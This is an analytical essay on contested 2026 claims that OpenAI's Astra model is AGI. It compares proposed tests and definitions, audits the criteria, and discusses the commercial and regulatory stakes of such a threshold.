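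AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), however, says that Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he did, that description doesn't specify which humans or how to compare systems with them.

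### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which holds an annual conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years. It could cite only experiments with earlier GPT models for the oldest test, Alan Turing's imitation game. In one of these, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

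Other proposed tests require a body or a lot of time. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the robot student test, a robot must attend university and earn a degree, and in AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must do the jobs people are paid for. Nobody appears to have tried any of these tests with Astra.

The AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The discovery is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together than of Astra's generality.

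The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the claims with a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes his division of the tasks into three groups:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write a short biography without making things up, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
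- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description.
- **The most accomplished people:** write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, make a Nobel-level discovery, and convert any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91 per cent sure of winning. A panel of judges will decide who wins.

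Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the tasks. Astra has come close on at least two. Its mastery of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an instance of the last task. But the tasks specify "almost any" game and "any" proof, which would take much more evidence to show than one benchmark and one proof. The bet also refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so Brundage might win it with several specialised systems, none of which is general.

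Even researchers who helped to establish the field disagree about what is missing. Musser interviewed three people with incompatible views for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in Scientific American. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things they weren't directly trained for. He treats generality and ability as separate, so in his view a system can be general even if it is bad at nearly everything.

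Joscha Bach, who works on machine consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, read far less and still learn better. This is close to Wang's emphasis on limited resources, but sets a standard well above human level. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a weak objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since matching an AI researcher at everything would be more than enough. The second would count against Astra under any definition that includes creativity.

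The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using criteria it had published in August 2025. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only requires a system to work in one domain under close supervision, which omits both the breadth and the autonomy in the definition. DeepMind's "competent AGI" level requires the skill of a median specialist on most tasks.

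| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language (Agüera y Arcas) | Handles many tasks without specific training | Met, as by much older models |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Forrester's own assessment | Met, according to Forrester |
| Imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably met |
| Learning from far less than a person reads (Bach) | Learned from an enormous amount of text | Not met |
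| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Excellent results on one kind of game | Not shown |
| Eight of the ten tasks | Partial evidence on at least two | No ruling yet |
| Most economically valuable work | No comparison across occupations | Not tested |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | No published rating | Not tested |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Not tested |
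| Coffee, student and employment tests | None | Not tested |
| Reward in every computable environment | Nobody can calculate it | Can't be tested exactly |
| Adaptation with limited resources (Wang) | Adapts within a task, using its notes | No threshold to apply |

Astra clearly meets only the least demanding standards, and it has no results on most of the others. The launch therefore gave people very little to agree on.

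The entry for adaptation also omits a dispute about where learning takes place. Forrester notes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when that session ends. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail, as long as it adapts to what people need. On his view, a version of Astra that kept good notes over a year would have been learning throughout.

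### Reasons for the disagreement

People want a definition of AGI for different purposes. A scientist may want one that explains how a system copes with new problems, and can accept a vague boundary. A contract needs a date on which rights change hands. Someone trying to prevent accidents may prefer a threshold that is too low over one that is too high, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. A forecaster needs an event that people can recognise, and small changes in its description can have large effects on the forecast. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or when they could do so for every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation consists of tasks. Both dates now look late, but the 69-year gap shows how much the wording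 mattered.

A second reason is that people tend to stop accepting a test of general intelligence once machines pass it. Chess, Go and conversation all once seemed to require general intelligence. Forrester accuses critics of moving the goalposts, and says that Marcus helped develop the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifted to his ten tasks. But Marcus's bet on those tasks came almost a year before the definition. ARC Prize didn't change its position when Astra succeeded either, because it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

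Dropping a test can also be the right response to evidence. Chess programs, for example, showed that a machine can play well without general intelligence. Dropping a test after a machine passes it can look like progress in understanding or like an excuse, depending on whether the person who drops it had said beforehand what passing would mean.

Developers also routinely report progress through benchmark scores, which doesn't require them to define AGI. OpenAI's launch page for Astra leads with scores such as 98 per cent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The company also reported 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. These scores help customers choose between models, but they can't establish that a model is AGI unless someone has specified which tests count and what score is enough. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI’s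 arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even strong results on many benchmarks are insufficient, because general intelligence also requires flexibility and reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key unknown.

Psychometrics could supply some of what is missing, but AI researchers have made little use of it. The AGI Society's summary of Astra's results gives a human comparison only for ARC-AGI-3. DeepMind's ten-faculty proposal still has no representative human sample, and almost nobody has checked whether ability tests work the same way in people and language models. Better measurement would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because even a perfect memory test can't show whether a system needs long-term memory to count as AGI.

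The last reason is that some of the people who say AGI has arrived have a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang's post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Forrester quotes Marcus as calling Huang's announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect, but without an agreed test readers have little to judge a claim by except who is making it.

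### Auditing definitions before applying them

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes examining a definition before anyone uses it to judge a system. The paper rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent people would agree on the outcome of a test based on it.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results.
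- **Autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard that a system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule will give comparable results over time.

A separate, unscored part of the audit records who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system has met it, who gains from that decision, who can check it and who can change the rule. The paper gives no overall score because adding up the ratings would hide the differences the audit is meant to show.

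The author then tested whether each family of definitions supports the common argument that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The last column shows the verdicts, which are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Are the systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
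| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are favourable |
| Economic output | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence of replaced labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
| Psychometric profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
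| Refusal to define AGI | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "well-educated adult". Matching such a person can mean doing better on many separate tasks, or it can mean having the person's whole range of abilities. Showing that a model meets the first standard can lead people to believe it also meets the second. GPT-5 easily met the first but not the second, because it scored zero on storing long-term memories.

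The ratings are open to dispute. The psychometric definition gets a "high" for testability, although graders choose their own questions. It also gets a "high" for comparison, partly because it uses population norms, but the battery has no human sample. "Partial" would be a reasonable rating for both. One person chose the definitions and rated them, and the paper acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the method. The table has no row for Legg and Hutter's formula or for Wang's definition.

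Some of the evidence has also become outdated quickly. The verdict on efficient learning relied on poor results on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but by September 2026 Astra had done very well on the newer ARC-AGI-3, although Chollet's definition hadn't changed. This is a reason to keep the audit of a definition separate from its application, since the audit can remain valid after the application is out of date.

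### One criterion or many

Some researchers think the search for a single criterion is a mistake. In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They say the term creates an illusion of consensus, makes value judgements look like technical facts, and encourages researchers to call a system general and put off saying what it is for. They recommend setting more specific goals and involving a wider range of people in choosing them. A hospital, for example, could set a goal of fewer missed diagnoses at the same cost and test systems against it.

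David Krakauer prefers to talk about several dimensions of intelligence, which fits his finding that the common factor in models' benchmark scores may be weakening. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

A philosophical version of this view comes from W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People who use these concepts competently keep disagreeing about them because the words both describe and praise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that "intelligence" is at least partly like this. Two people could agree on exactly what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one values learning and the other finished work.

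The main reply is that some decisions can't wait for a debate about values to finish. A contract or regulation that refers to AGI needs a threshold, because the term has an effect even while its meaning is disputed. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows what can happen without one. Under the original 2019 terms, OpenAI would make the initial decision that it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

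The companies had billions of dollars at stake and could still do without an AGI threshold for their payments. They haven't said why they made these changes, so the history doesn't prove that the AGI clause was unworkable. By the time Brockman spoke of an AGI era, his words had much less effect on what they owed each other than they would have had a year earlier.

Safety rules can also use narrower triggers that don't require deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's rules include a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach it, and that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted users. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses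 systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number is easy to check but is only a rough guide to ability, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad have less room to adjust a threshold than OpenAI and Microsoft did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1 per cent of global investment in AI but produce 6.6 per cent of global economic output. They often have to regulate using categories written by foreign companies and institutions. The paper recommends that governments keep enough expertise to question an imported definition of AGI, apply it themselves, and refuse later changes that don't suit them. It does not recommend that each country invent its own definition.
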